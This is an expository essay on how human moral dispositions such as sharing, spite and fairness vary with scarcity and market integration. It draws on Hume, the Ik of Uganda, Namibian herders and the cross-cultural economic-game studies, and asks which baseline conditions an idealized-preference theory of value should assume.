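# How Human Moral Dispositions Vary with Environment, and Which Conditions an Idealized-Preference Procedure Should Assume

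## How moral dispositions depend on surroundings, and what it means to idealize a preference

A moral disposition is a standing tendency to share or cooperate with others, or to punish, trust or exclude them, in given kinds of situation. These tendencies differ between people and between societies, and anthropologists, economists and psychologists have linked some of the differences to scarcity, trade, danger and how easily people can leave their group. The variation matters to ethics because several theories define what is valuable as what people would want under ideal conditions, such as if they knew more or had reflected for longer. These theories have to start from particular people, whose dispositions may partly reflect where they grew up.

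The idea that morality depends on circumstances is old. In *Of Justice*, section three of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume asked what would happen to the rules of property if the human situation changed. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, he argued, nobody would bother to call an object "mine", since its owner could easily replace it. Hume noted that people already treat air this way, and that in a country with ample land and little water, people may own the water but not the land. He thought the rules of property would also lapse if scarcity were so extreme that no amount of thrift could save most people. Shipwreck survivors grab whatever floats without asking whose it was, and Hume doubted that anyone would call it a crime to divide bread equally by force in a famine.

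Hume argued that the usefulness of justice also depends on people's character. If everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves, promises and property boundaries would be pointless. If a decent man fell among ruffians, he would have to arm himself with whatever weapon he could find. Justice is therefore useful only between these extremes, where goods are scarce but labour can increase them, and where people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fairness. Philosophers call these conditions the circumstances of justice.

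Hume concluded that outside the middle range the rules are no longer useful and so no longer bind people. This conclusion is about obligation and leaves open whether people's characters change. His starving citizen acts from "necessity and self-preservation", which anyone might do without having become a worse person. He did think that every other social virtue would flourish amid plenty, but he offered no evidence for it. He also treated scarcity and generosity as separate conditions that a thought experiment can vary one at a time, but whether a change in scarcity also changes how generous people are is an empirical question.

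### Reaction norms

Biologists have a term for the relationship at issue. In 1909 the German zoologist Richard Woltereck, who worked on water fleas, introduced the reaction norm: the rule by which one and the same organism develops or behaves differently in different environments. For a moral disposition the rule looks like this:

d = f(g, e)

Here g is the person's biological inheritance, e is the environment, including the one the person grew up in, and d is the resulting disposition.

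Desert locusts show such a rule operating within hours. Rogers, Cullen and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid behavioural gregarization in the desert locust, Schistocerca gregaria entails synchronous changes*, reanalysed experiments in which a single locust spent about eight minutes in a small arena, with thirty others behind a perforated screen at one end. Of the locusts reared in isolation, 16% approached the group. This rose to 47.5% after one hour of crowding with other locusts and 55% after four hours, which is not statistically different from the figure for locusts that had always lived in crowds. Stroking the hind legs with a paintbrush for four hours had a similar effect, with 60% of the stroked locusts approaching, against 23% of the controls. Because the stroking did not alter the group behind the screen, the difference came from a change in the locusts' own dispositions.

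A made-up human case shows why f matters more than any single value of d. Suppose Ann would give away four coins in ten if she had grown up in security and one in ten if she had grown up through a famine, while Ben would give three either way. Ann is then more generous than Ben in one world and less generous in the other, and the question "how generous is Ann?" has no answer until someone fills in e. (Real researchers never get to see Ann twice. They have to compare different people in different places, or assign people to conditions at random.)

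### Three ways an environment can act

An environment can also change what people do without changing d. We can write behaviour as b = h(d, s), where s is a person's current situation, such as money in hand, prices, and the chance of getting caught. A behavioural response is a change in b caused by a change in s, while what the person cares about stays the same.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017), in *Are the rich more selfish than the poor*, tried to isolate a response of this kind. They put envelopes that seemed to be misdelivered into the mailboxes of 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. Each held a card from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either cash or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use. Rich households returned 81% of the envelopes and poor households 38%. But poor households became less likely to return the transfer cards as more time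 passed since their last payday. After adjusting for financial pressure and for the greater value of a euro to a poorer person, the researchers found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others. This last result depends on a model's assumptions, so it is weaker evidence than the return rates, but it shows how the two groups could behave so differently without differing in their values.

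Developmental calibration, by contrast, is a lasting change in dispositions caused by the conditions in which a person grew up. The cleanest evidence comes from a trial in Cologne and Bonn. Researchers randomly chose 212 of 590 children, all about eight years old and from families with low incomes, little education or a single parent, and offered them a volunteer mentor for an afternoon a week for up to a year. Abeler, Falk and Kosse (2021), in *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty*, tested the children about four years after the mentoring ended. Each child silently predicted a die roll, rolled the die in private, and earned 2.50 euros for reporting a correct prediction. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest children would be right only one time in six, so the excess gives the share who lied. It was 58% in the control group and 44% among those offered a mentor. About 30%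 of the children had dropped out by then, at similar rates in both groups. In the same trial, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, found that the offer of a mentor raised a combined score for altruism, trust and everyday helpfulness by 27% of a standard deviation, and that the effect persisted two years later.

People also carry rules of conduct that they learned from others, and these norms may outlast the conditions that produced them. Diplomats at the United Nations provided a test, because immunity let them ignore New York parking fines until late 2002. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) counted the unpaid tickets. Diplomats from countries that rank as corrupt in surveys had many more, with Egypt's at about 141 per diplomat per year, while the Scandinavian missions had none. All of them faced the same streets and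 the same absence of punishment, so they had brought the difference with them. When the city gained the power to confiscate offenders' license plates, violations fell by about 98%. Enforcement therefore had a bigger effect than the norm, though it presumably changed the diplomats' behaviour and not their moral views.

These categories overlap. *Evoked and transmitted culture models* places behaviour evoked by surroundings and behaviour passed between people on one continuum, with language near one end and family size closer to the other. The mentoring trial falls somewhere in the middle. Kosse and colleagues attribute roughly 40% of the effect to contact with a highly prosocial adult, and a child who copies such an adult is learning a norm as much as adjusting to a kinder world. The parking data are ambiguous in the opposite direction, since growing up among corrupt officials might calibrate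 a person's dispositions as well as teach a rule.

The distinction matters, though, for a theory that derives value from idealized preferences. If poverty only changes what people are able to do, it leaves the values to be extrapolated untouched, and the theorist can ignore the unreturned envelope. But if a person's childhood changes how much they mind lying, it has changed the values the theory starts from, and there may be no unaltered set to recover. An inherited norm is harder to classify, because its holder might drop it on learning that the conditions behind it had passed, or might by then value it for its own sake.

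### What the games measure

Much of the evidence on human dispositions comes from economic games, in which strangers make anonymous decisions about real money. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Researchers interpret the gift as a willingness to share without fear of the consequences. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* that university students most commonly give nothing, and that their average gift is usually 20 to 30% of the money.

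In the ultimatum game, the responder can veto the proposer's offer. If the proposer offers 2 of 10 coins and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 8 and the responder gets 2. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who refuses gives up 2 coins to punish a stingy offer, and students refuse offers of 20% about half the time. Students offer 40 to 45% on average, but these offers are harder to interpret, because a purely selfish proposer who expected refusals would also offer half. At that refusal rate, an offer of 2 earns the proposer 4 coins on average, while an even split that nobody refuses earns 5.

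In the public goods game, four players each hold 10 coins and may put any number into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Players get back only half a coin for each coin they contribute. If all four give everything, each ends with 20, but if one gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15. Researchers measure cooperation by how much players contribute. Students contribute 40 to 60% of their coins on average in a single round, but their contributions drift towards zero when they play repeatedly with the same partners.

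A third-party punishment game adds a bystander to the dictator game. For example, the bystander might hold 5 coins and be able to spend 1 to take 3 from the dictator. If the dictator kept all 10 coins and the bystander pays, the dictator ends with 7, the bystander with 4 and the recipient still with nothing. Since the bystander was not harmed and gains nothing by paying, researchers treat the payment as evidence of a willingness to enforce a norm at one's own expense.

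The joy-of-destruction game is designed to measure plain nastiness. Two players have 10 coins each, and each can pay 1 to destroy 5 of the other's; if both do it, both are left with 4. Jeon and Mago (2026) review experiments with this game in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 10% of players destroyed when the victim would know who was responsible, and 25.8% did when the loss could also have been due to chance. But more than half of the destroyers in the second condition expected their own money to be destroyed too. In four experiments where only one player could destroy, and so had nothing to fear from the other, the rates were 0%, 4%, 11% and 15.5%. The same act can therefore come from malice or from fear, and a person who destroys out of fear may hold no grudge once the threat is gone.

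*Preferences and constraints* (Pisor, Gervais and colleagues, 2020) argues that economic games can reveal preferences that daily life hides, but that their results are easy to misread. Where custom obliges people to share whenever someone asks, a stingy person cannot act stingily, but a private decision in a game can reveal that preference. In one game, Tsimane' villagers in Bolivia divided coins among strangers shown in photographs, and were 60% less likely to give to someone from a group that they saw as having good access to markets. This could be mistaken for parochial cooperation, the habit of helping one's own group more than outsiders. In interviews, however, the villagers often said that they preferred to give to people in greater need, and the Tsimane' commonly regard themselves as poorer than their neighbours.

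The more serious doubt is that the games may predict little about behaviour outside them. *Variability in repeated economic games* cites a meta-analysis by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez in which game decisions correlated with social behaviour in the field at only 0.14, or about 2% of the variation. Individuals are not very consistent over time either. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* reports correlations between a person's choices on two occasions of around 0.6 after six weeks in one study and 0.36 after four months in another. In *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, giving more real money was linked to politeness but not to compassion, which suggests that people give in these games partly because it is expected.

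The games can still be useful for comparing societies, because noise in individual choices tends to average out over a group. But an average difference between two groups might reflect different rules about how to treat strangers, or different guesses about what the game is, even if people in both groups care equally. Game results are most informative about values when the researchers also know what the players believed and could afford, or when chance determined who lived under which conditions.

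### Idealized preferences and their starting point

The theories that rely on ideal conditions share a common form, and David Lewis's definition of value as what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions is one instance:

x is valuable for A if A would favour x after procedure P, starting from baseline conditions B.

P is the idealization procedure, which improves a person in specified ways and produces the preferences that the theory treats as authoritative. It might supply all the relevant facts, remove contradictions, or allow for long and vivid reflection. B is the environment and upbringing that the procedure takes as its starting point. The question here concerns B, although most of the philosophical discussion is about P, including how much information is enough and why a better-informed self should have any authority over the actual one.

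The procedure P works on a disposition, which the reaction norm gives as f(g, B), so the verdict is P(f(g, B)). This verdict is independent of B only if P gives the same result from every starting disposition. Suppose the two versions of Ann are each asked whether to share a grain store with the next village. Full information would correct any false belief, such as that the neighbours are secretly hoarding. If the Ann who lived through famine refused only because of that belief, the two versions would now agree. But if she gives less weight to her neighbours' hunger, she can know every fact about it and still refuse. A stronger procedure that made her imagine their lives in detail might change her mind, but someone would have to show that it did so by correcting a mistake and not by changing her disposition as another upbringing would.

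A theorist who doesn't specify B assumes, by default, people as they are now. That is only one candidate. Others are people raised in security and a mixture of many upbringings. "As they are now" also covers more than one condition. It includes both the children in Cologne and Bonn who won the draw for a mentor and those who lost it, and four years later the two groups differed in how often they would lie for 2.50 euros.

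## Scarcity: the Ik of Uganda and the herders of southern Namibia

Hume thought that a severe enough famine would suspend the rules of property, but he left open whether it would also change people's characters. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull believed he had seen scarcity do this to the Ik, a few thousand people in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda who farm, keep bees, hunt and gather. He did fieldwork among them between 1964 and 1967. In *The Mountain People* (1972) he described mothers who put their children out to fend for themselves at the age of three, and relatives who snatched food from each other. He called the Ik "the loveless people" and argued that long scarcity had given them a culture of selfishness. To eliminate this culture, he proposed rounding the Ik up and resettling them in groups of about ten, without regard to kinship, too far away to return.

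Turnbull claimed that the Ik's selfishness was an inherited norm. If he was right, it should have persisted after the food came back. Many readers accepted his claim. The biologist Richard Dawkins cited the Ik's "utter selfishness" in 1976 as an example of how much human cultures differ.

But Turnbull's stay coincided with an unusually bad famine. Drought struck in 1965 and 1966, and several children and old people he knew died. The Ik still remember 1966 as a terrible year. They had also lost their best hunting grounds to a national park. Turnbull recorded all this but took the behaviour he saw for the Ik's normal way of life. When the linguist Bernd Heine visited in 1983, the people he met were so unlike those in Turnbull's book that he sometimes felt he was dealing with a different population.

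The anthropologist Cathryn Townsend spent all of 2016 and parts of the next two years with the Ik. She found that neighbours routinely gave each other food and that a hungry person could join a friend's meal without asking. The Ik told her they share more in the dry months, which they call the hunger season. They had also taken in a widow and her baby from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often raid them.

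Townsend and three colleagues then ran a dictator game with 120 Ik adults from 18 villages. Each player could share 2,000 shillings, about a day's wage, with an anonymous member of the community. The 30 players who heard only the plain instructions gave 23% on average. The researchers told some of the others that the recipient was in need, asked some about the Earth spirits that many Ik believe punish people who don't share, and did both with a final group. Only the combination raised gifts significantly. All 120 players together gave an average of about 30%.

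The researchers pooled 17 studies from other societies, where the average gift was 35%. From the spread of those results, they calculated that the next society should fall between 19% and 52%. The Ik's 23% is within that range, but almost any society would be, and the most common Ik gift was nothing. However, cash is scarce there and people need it for things like medical treatment, while the sharing Townsend saw was mostly of food. The game shows that the Ik are not wildly unusual, but the fieldwork is better evidence that they are generous.

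### What the famine changed

Townsend, Athena Aktipis and Lee Cronk argued in Anthropology News (2021) that Turnbull had mistaken the effects of starvation for culture. On the simplest version of this view, he saw a behavioural response: the Ik stopped helping each other because they had no food or strength to spare, and started again when they could.

Starvation can also change how people feel about others, as well as limiting what they can do for them. The same article describes a wartime study at the University of Minnesota in which 36 conscientious objectors lost over a quarter of their body weight during six months of semi-starvation. The effects included apathy, quarrelsomeness, social withdrawal and irrational hatred of others. This is a real change in disposition, but it depends on present conditions, like the locusts' change after a few hours of crowding. A theorist who wants to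 know what the Ik value would presumably not ask them during a famine.

The restudy is much weaker evidence about developmental calibration. Anyone who was a child in 1966 was about fifty or older by 2016, so if a childhood famine made people permanently less generous, older players should have given less, but age made no difference. However, the average player was 34, so few can have lived through that famine, and some of the younger ones would have lived through another in 1981. It is also unclear whether the Ik's sharing norms survived the famine or people rebuilt them afterwards. Among the Maasai, relationships of mutual aid broke down during droughts and epidemics in the late nineteenth century and later recovered.

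### Spite and cooperation in Namibia

A cleaner test would keep the culture the same and vary only the shortage. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) came close to this in *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, which studied livestock herders in southern Namibia. Their earlier working paper, *Resource scarcity, spite and cooperation* (2013), gives a fuller account. In the west of the region, rocky ground lets water soak in, and each hectare produces 400 to 800 kilograms of plant growth in a season. In the east, where the soil is different, a hectare produces less than 100 kilograms. Population density is almost the same in both areas, about one person per five square kilometres. All the participants were Nama Christians who spoke the same language, and most lived off their animals.

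Nastier people are unlikely to have drifted, or been pushed, onto the worse land, because newcomers need permission to settle and there had been no migration in any of the places studied in the previous ten years.

The researchers recruited 60 people from each area for the joy-of-destruction game. In the low-yield area, 40% of players paid to destroy a partner's money, compared with 23% in the high-yield area. The statistical evidence for this gap is moderate, because the reported p-value of 0.04 is one-sided and a two-sided test would roughly double it. However, the gap remained when the researchers controlled for herd size, beliefs and family ties.

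To help tell fear from malice, the researchers also asked players what they expected their partners to do. The published percentages imply that about a quarter of players in each area expected an attack, so people on the poor land were no more fearful. But they were more likely to attack, both when they expected an attack (93% against 69%) and when they did not (22% against 7%). The second difference is hard to explain by fear.

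Living on poor land went with more spite but had no visible effect on cooperation, which suggests that scarcity doesn't simply make people less moral. In the public goods game, people in the low-yield area contributed 47% of their money and people in the high-yield area 45%, which is not a significant difference. Of the 38 people who destroyed a partner's money, 37 contributed something to the common pot. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when everyone can gain, but worry more about falling behind when nobody can. If so, a single measure of how prosocial these herders are would be too coarse.

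The order of the games affected cooperation more than the area people lived in. People who played the destruction game first contributed an average of 3.86 of their 10 dollars, compared with 5.30 for those who played the public goods game first. That difference is about five times the difference between the two areas.

The study is good evidence that scarcity is associated with spite among otherwise similar people, but weak evidence about how one leads to the other. Because the shortage is lasting, the herders may have become more spiteful while growing up, or learned spite from their elders. But the researchers ran the sessions at the end of the dry season, when pasture was scarcest, so the players may have been responding to that year's conditions. The study also compared only two areas, so any other difference between them could be responsible for the extra spite.

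### Findings in the other direction

Elsewhere, hardship makes people more generous. Howe, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Resource Sharing, and Environmental Risk*, ran a modified public goods game with 136 villagers on the Kamchatka Peninsula in north-eastern Siberia. Players divided 50 "hours" between working alone, which earned them 10 rubles an hour, and group work, which earned 20 rubles an hour for the group to split. In some versions, one player chosen by a die roll then lost everything, as if the catch had spoiled, and the others could send money. When players gave without knowing who had worked for the group, the unlucky player received 162 rubles on average and the others 43 each. When players could build a reputation over several rounds, the unlucky player received 259.

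None of this led the villagers to put more hours into group work. In the reputation version, each hour of group work brought an unlucky player about 5.66 rubles in extra gifts and a lucky one 4 rubles in earnings. With a one-in-five chance of bad luck, an hour of group work was worth an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5.66 ≈ 4.3 rubles, compared with 0.8 × 10 = 8 rubles for an hour of working alone. As in Namibia, hardship changed how people treated each other but not how much they contributed.

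Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Scarcity and Cooperation*, tried to create a feeling of scarcity in the laboratory. Sixty Chinese students estimated the number of dots on a screen and needed at least one token left at the end to win a small reward. The experimenters kept half the students at about one token and the other half at about ten. Between rounds, the students played a public goods game. When around 70% of the other players contributed, the students with about one token contributed 58% of the time and those with about ten contributed 39% of the time. When only 30% of the other players contributed, both groups did so less than a quarter of the time. Two more experiments, with 54 and 70 students, had similar results. Scarcity seems to have made these students more likely to contribute when most other players did, which doesn't mean it made them care more about those players.

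In *How perceived scarcity predicted cooperation during early pandemic lockdown*, Civai, Caserotti and colleagues (2022) asked 900 adults in the United Kingdom during the first lockdowns how much of an imaginary £100 they would put into a fund that their council would double and share out. Material hardship, such as trouble with income, bills, groceries or healthcare, did not significantly predict how much they said they would give. People who missed friends, family and the things they enjoyed said they would give slightly more. But the money was hypothetical, and few of these people can have been close to going hungry.

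### Punishment and favouritism

Scarcity may also make people less willing to punish. In Liang and Li's *When resources run short* (2026), 70 students watched unfair dictators and could pay to reduce their earnings, once with a participation fee of 3 yuan and once with a fee of 15. The students spent 7.0 tokens per decision on punishment with the small fee and 8.6 with the large one. A second experiment with 41 students found the same pattern on two occasions two months apart. But the difference in the first experiment was no longer significant when Liang and Li used only the first condition each student faced. They also concede that part of the difference may be an ordinary income effect, in which people with less money buy less of everything, including punishment, and which would not be evidence about the students' sense of fairness.

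Farmers in Afghanistan were likewise less willing to punish unfair players in a dictator game during the lean season than after the harvest. Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024), who review this field experiment in *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, interpret the drop as leniency among neighbours who may soon need leniency themselves. So people may punish less because they can't afford to or because they are being merciful, and we can't tell which from the amount they spend.

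The same review finds that scarcity usually makes cooperation more parochial. People who feel short of money, for instance, give more to local charities than to international ones. Exceptions include Thai rice farmers, who favoured their own group more after the harvest than before it, and Guatemalan coffee farmers, who did so more during the harvest.

### Why the results conflict

Whether everyone runs short at once may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose two families each need 10 sacks of grain to get through the year, and that a good field yields 14 and a bad one 6. If only one field fails, a gift of 4 sacks saves the unlucky family and leaves the lucky one with the 10 it needs. If both fail, each family has only 6 sacks, and one that gives away 4 will starve. An arrangement to help whoever is in need works well in the first case but breaks down in the second, even if the families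 care about each other just as much.

In the Kamchatka game, only one player at a time lost everything, which is the first case. The Ik's ordinary hunger season is also closer to it, since some granaries run out before others, while the famine of 1966 left everyone in need at once. The Namibian herders are somewhere in between. A drought hits all of them and they compete for the same grass, but they still gain from maintaining water points and watching each other's animals. This could explain why they cooperate as much as their better-off neighbours but are quicker to hurt a rival.

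How long the shortage lasts could matter too. The anthropologist Robert Dirks compared famines across many societies and found that people may share more when food first runs short, then withdraw as they weaken. Visitors who arrived a few months apart could therefore describe the same village differently.

*Material Scarcity and Unethical Economic Behavior* (Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 44 studies with 6,921 participants, mainly of cheating and similar conduct rather than cooperation. Among temporary forms of scarcity, hunger and thirst increased such behaviour by 39% of a standard deviation, lack of money by 24%, and mere reminders of scarcity by 32%. Low social class, the paper's measure of chronic scarcity, had no detectable effect (2%). In one set of experiments it reviews, hungry or thirsty people cheated more to get what would relieve them but not to get other things,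 which looks like a response to a pressing need rather than a general loss of scruples.

However, social class is a poor proxy for living on bad land. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a larger meta-analysis, which did find that people of higher social class are slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative. The correlation was 0.065 when others could see what people did and 0.016 in private, so concern for reputation may explain some of it.

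The laboratory experiments also can't show what growing up with scarcity does to people. A student who is down to one token has been "poor" for a few minutes and knows that it will soon be over, so the experiments can only show how people react to a brief shortage. The effects of upbringing matter more for an idealization procedure, because it can assume that people are no longer hungry but has to start from people who grew up in a particular environment.

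People who grew up with enough would be a natural baseline, one that excludes both the starving Ik and the extra spite in Namibia, but they may have less reason to share. Hume expected the social virtues to flourish amid plenty. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard concluded otherwise from his fieldwork among the Nuer: "It is scarcity not sufficiency that makes people generous." One Ik man told Townsend that a person who keeps a full granary to himself will still run out in the hunger season, and that nobody will share with him then. People who had never faced a hunger season would lack that reason to share, and they might not have learned the habit.

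## Markets: bargaining and sharing games in fifteen small-scale societies

In the best-known cross-cultural experiments, people who live by buying and selling were more generous than people who produce their own food, at least when dividing money with strangers. One might have expected the reverse, because a household that can buy grain in the hunger season depends less on whether its neighbours will share.

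The research in fifteen societies began with an odd result from 1996, when the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in south-eastern Peru. Proposers offered 26% of the money on average, far less than students usually offer, and responders refused only one offer. When Henrich used the same procedure with graduate students in Los Angeles, they offered 48%. Earlier comparisons between countries had found little variation, but nearly all the players had been university students.

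Twelve field researchers then took the game to 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, including foragers, herders and farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results, and a longer paper followed in 2005. Players did not know who their partners were, played only once, and usually divided at least a day's wage. The researchers also ran six public goods games and three dictator games.

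Average ultimatum offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community. The Quichua of Ecuador offered about as little as the Machiguenga. Responders varied just as much. The Tsimane' of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although almost half were for 30% or less. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, refused 24% of offers. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones. People did not consistently play to maximize their own money in any of the 15 societies.

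### What predicted the offers

The researchers ranked the societies on two scales. The first, payoffs to cooperation, was how much people's livelihoods depend on working with others outside their immediate family. The second, market integration, was how much people live by buying and selling. The fieldworkers produced each ranking by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until nobody needed to move.

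In the 2001 analysis, the two rankings together explained 68% of the variation between societies in average offers. For the 2005 paper, Henrich and colleagues combined market integration with settlement size and political complexity, because the three tend to rise together. With this broader index the adjusted figure was 47%. The fitted equation was:

average offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × payoffs to cooperation + 1.2 × market integration

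The Machiguenga score 1 for payoffs to cooperation and 4.5 for market integration, so the equation predicts an offer of about 34%. Lamalera scores 7 and 9, which gives about 52%. The predicted gap is in the right direction but smaller than the actual one. The difference in payoffs to cooperation accounts for 12.6 points of the predicted gap, and the difference in market integration accounts for 5.4. Lamalera's whalers hunt in large canoes with crews of a dozen or more, while a Machiguenga family can manage almost entirely by itself.

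These percentages describe averages for whole societies. A player's society explained only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. If the two rankings explain roughly half of that, they explain about 6% of the variation between individuals. Age, sex, wealth and schooling did not explain the rest. Two Machiguenga players could therefore differ a good deal, so a theorist who asks what "the Machiguenga" would want is asking about an average.

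It is also hard to be sure that markets cause the share of the effect attributed to them, because people who trade more also meet more strangers and are more likely to live under chiefs or states. Across the 15 societies, the ranking for market integration had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking for anonymous dealings and 0.91 with the ranking for political complexity. The researchers said they had no way of knowing which way the causation ran.

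### How the Aché and the Hadza share meat

The Aché of Paraguay lived entirely by foraging until about three decades before the study, and they still go on long hunting trips. Hunters often leave their kill outside the camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful. The camp then divides the meat equally among the other households, and the hunters who made the kill forgo their share. The amount of meat a man brings back is not consistently related to the amount his family receives.

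In the ultimatum game, 79% of Aché proposers offered 40% or half, and another 16% offered more than half. Nobody refused any of the 51 offers. The researchers suggest that the players saw the money as something like a carcass to be shared. This interpretation fits, but the players did not make the connection unaided. To make sure they understood the rules, the anthropologist Kim Hill had compared the game to the way they divide an animal's fat.

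The Hadza share meat too, but with complaints. Some hunters wait outside the camp until nightfall so that they can sneak meat into their shelters. They share because they fear gossip and ostracism, and it is hard to hide anything in a small camp where everyone eats in public. (Owning trousers helps, because they have pockets.)

In the ultimatum game, Hadza proposers offered 33% on average, and responders refused 43% of the offers of 20% or less. Given those refusals, the average offer was close to the one that would have earned proposers the most money. In the dictator game, where nobody can refuse, the Hadza gave only 20%. The Tsimane' dropped much less, from 37% in the ultimatum game to 32% in the dictator game. Fear of refusal therefore seems to explain much of what Hadza proposers offered.

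Both peoples share food extensively, but the games and the ethnography together suggest that the Hadza depend more on enforcement, a difference that might not show in a record of who ate what. This matters for idealized preferences because a person who shares out of fear might stop if the ideal conditions removed the threat.

The Aché also show that people can be generous to each other without much commerce. They rank in the lower half for market integration, yet they offered more than the Orma of Kenya or the herders of Mongolia, who trade far more. Their high score for payoffs to cooperation fits the equation better than their market integration score does.

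### Counting purchased calories

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reported a second round of games with 2,148 people from 15 populations, ten of them new. Instead of ranking market integration subjectively, the researchers measured the percentage of its calories that each household bought and averaged this over each community. The Hadza bought none of their calories, the Tsimane' 7%, the Samburu herders of Kenya 69%, and the participants in Missouri and in Accra, Ghana, 100%.

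The team also tightened the procedures. In the first round, Lamalera's players had divided cigarettes instead of cash, some researchers had invented low offers to see whether people would refuse them, and the stakes had varied. In the second round, the fieldworkers sampled adults at random, used the same translated script everywhere, set the stake at a day's local wage and deceived nobody. All 15 populations played the dictator game, which only three societies had played in the first round. Most also played the newly added third-party punishment game, so the researchers could measure fairness with and without a threat of punishment.

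Dictator gifts were about 17 percentage points higher in communities that buy all their food than in those that buy none, with religion, age, income and other characteristics held constant. The difference was about 10 points for ultimatum offers and 11 in the third-party game. Average dictator gifts ranged from 26% to 47% across the populations, so 17 points is most of that range. Market integration alone explained 52% of the variation between populations in average dictator gifts.

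People who followed Islam or Christianity offered about 10 points more in the ultimatum game than people who followed a local religion or none. The difference was about 6 points and statistically uncertain in the dictator game, and almost zero in the third-party game. The combined effects of religion and markets increase offers by 23, 20 and 11 points in the three games. But 89% of the participants followed one of the two world religions, and the others were concentrated in a few places. The effect of religion on offers disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent, but the effect of markets remained.

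Willingness to punish instead rose with the size of the community. For the third-party game, the model predicts that bystanders in a settlement of 50 people would most commonly pay to punish no offer at all, while those in one of 5,000 would most commonly punish any offer below half. Henrich argues that gossip and reputation keep people in line where everyone knows everyone, but larger communities need people to punish strangers.

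In the ultimatum game, people in more market-integrated communities accepted lower offers, once community size was held constant, so market integration did not make them more willing to punish. Their own higher offers are therefore unlikely to come from fear of refusal. The dictator game results support this, since recipients in that game could not refuse. This makes the 2010 study better evidence about people's motives than the first project, where ultimatum offers could reflect either fairness or caution.

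The Au were an exception, buying 1% of their calories but giving a lot, as they had in the first project. To find out whether this was a fluke, the researchers added a second population from Papua New Guinea, the Sursurunga, and found the same combination of high offers and little trade. Without the Au, market integration explains 71% of the variation in dictator gifts instead of 52%. The researchers point out that two New Guinea populations out of 15 are too many for a representative sample, but both are still examples of people who give generously with little trade.

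### Three explanations

Henrich and his colleagues think that people learn fairness to strangers as a norm. In their view, trade between people who will never meet again works better when both expect fair treatment, so groups with a norm of fairness trade more and prosper, and other groups imitate them or are absorbed by them. Children who grow up in such a group come to value fair dealing for its own sake. As evidence, the 2005 paper cites experiments in the United States which found that second-graders are quite selfish, and that concern for equity grows slowly over the first two decades of life and changes little afterwards.

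In the first project, the people who traded most within a society mostly did not make the highest offers, as they should have if trading itself taught people to be fair. Wage work was not significantly related to ultimatum offers in six societies, although Orma wage workers did offer more. Among the Tsimane', a village's distance along the river from San Borja, the only market town, made no difference to how people played. Henrich can answer that a norm belongs to the whole community, so someone who rarely goes to market can learn it from someone who goes often. This is plausible, but then comparisons within a community cannot easily count against the theory.

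The causation could also run from fairness to trade. People who already treat strangers fairly make better trading partners, and a village of such people will attract more trade. The norm theory includes this possibility, since under it markets and fairness reinforce each other. But if fairness mostly came first, giving people access to markets would do little to make them fairer.

A third explanation is that the games remind people of a local rule for a particular kind of transaction, so their choices are weaker evidence of how much they care about strangers in general. The Orma immediately recognized the public goods game as a *harambee*, a collection for a school or road to which richer households are expected to give more. Richer Orma contributed more in that game, but wealth made no difference to Orma offers in the ultimatum game. Among the Au and Gnau, a large gift puts the receiver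 in the giver's debt, which would explain why responders turned down offers of more than half the money.

Games played for cash with anonymous partners may suit people who are used to shops. Henrich acknowledges that the design seems to draw on norms for dealing with strangers in markets, and this was partly the aim. Low offers from people who rarely use money may therefore show only that they had no rule to apply. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* notes that earlier anonymous games in small-scale societies matched real-life cooperation poorly.

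Reminders of commerce can also lower cooperation. The 2005 paper describes experiments in which students contributed less to a public goods game when it was presented as an investment than when the same game was presented as a community event. The students had presumably learned to behave one way with investors and another with neighbours. If the researchers had used only one description, their estimate of how cooperative the students were would have depended on which one they chose.

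If markets teach people to value fairness to strangers, the baseline conditions for an idealization procedure should include how much someone traded or grew up among traders. If people who are already fair are more likely to enter markets, they might have had the same dispositions without them. If the games only prompt players to follow a rule about cash, a Machiguenga player who offers 15% and a Missouri player who offers half may care equally about other people, and the procedure would start from values that differ less than their offers do.

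### Villages of one people

In 2011 the anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace challenged the cultural interpretation. They ran a public goods game in several villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of India, and found that differences between villages accounted for 4% of the variation in contributions. They considered this comparable to the 12% that the first project had found between societies. If villages with the same culture differ about as much as separate peoples do, researchers who sample one village per people could mistake the effects of local demography or ecology for those of culture.

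Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, replied that they had sampled several communities in most of their societies. In the second project, behaviour varied more between societies than between communities of the same society: 23.5% versus 3% of the variation in ultimatum offers, 10.5% versus 4.5% for dictator gifts, and 37.9% versus 2.8% for willingness to punish as a bystander.

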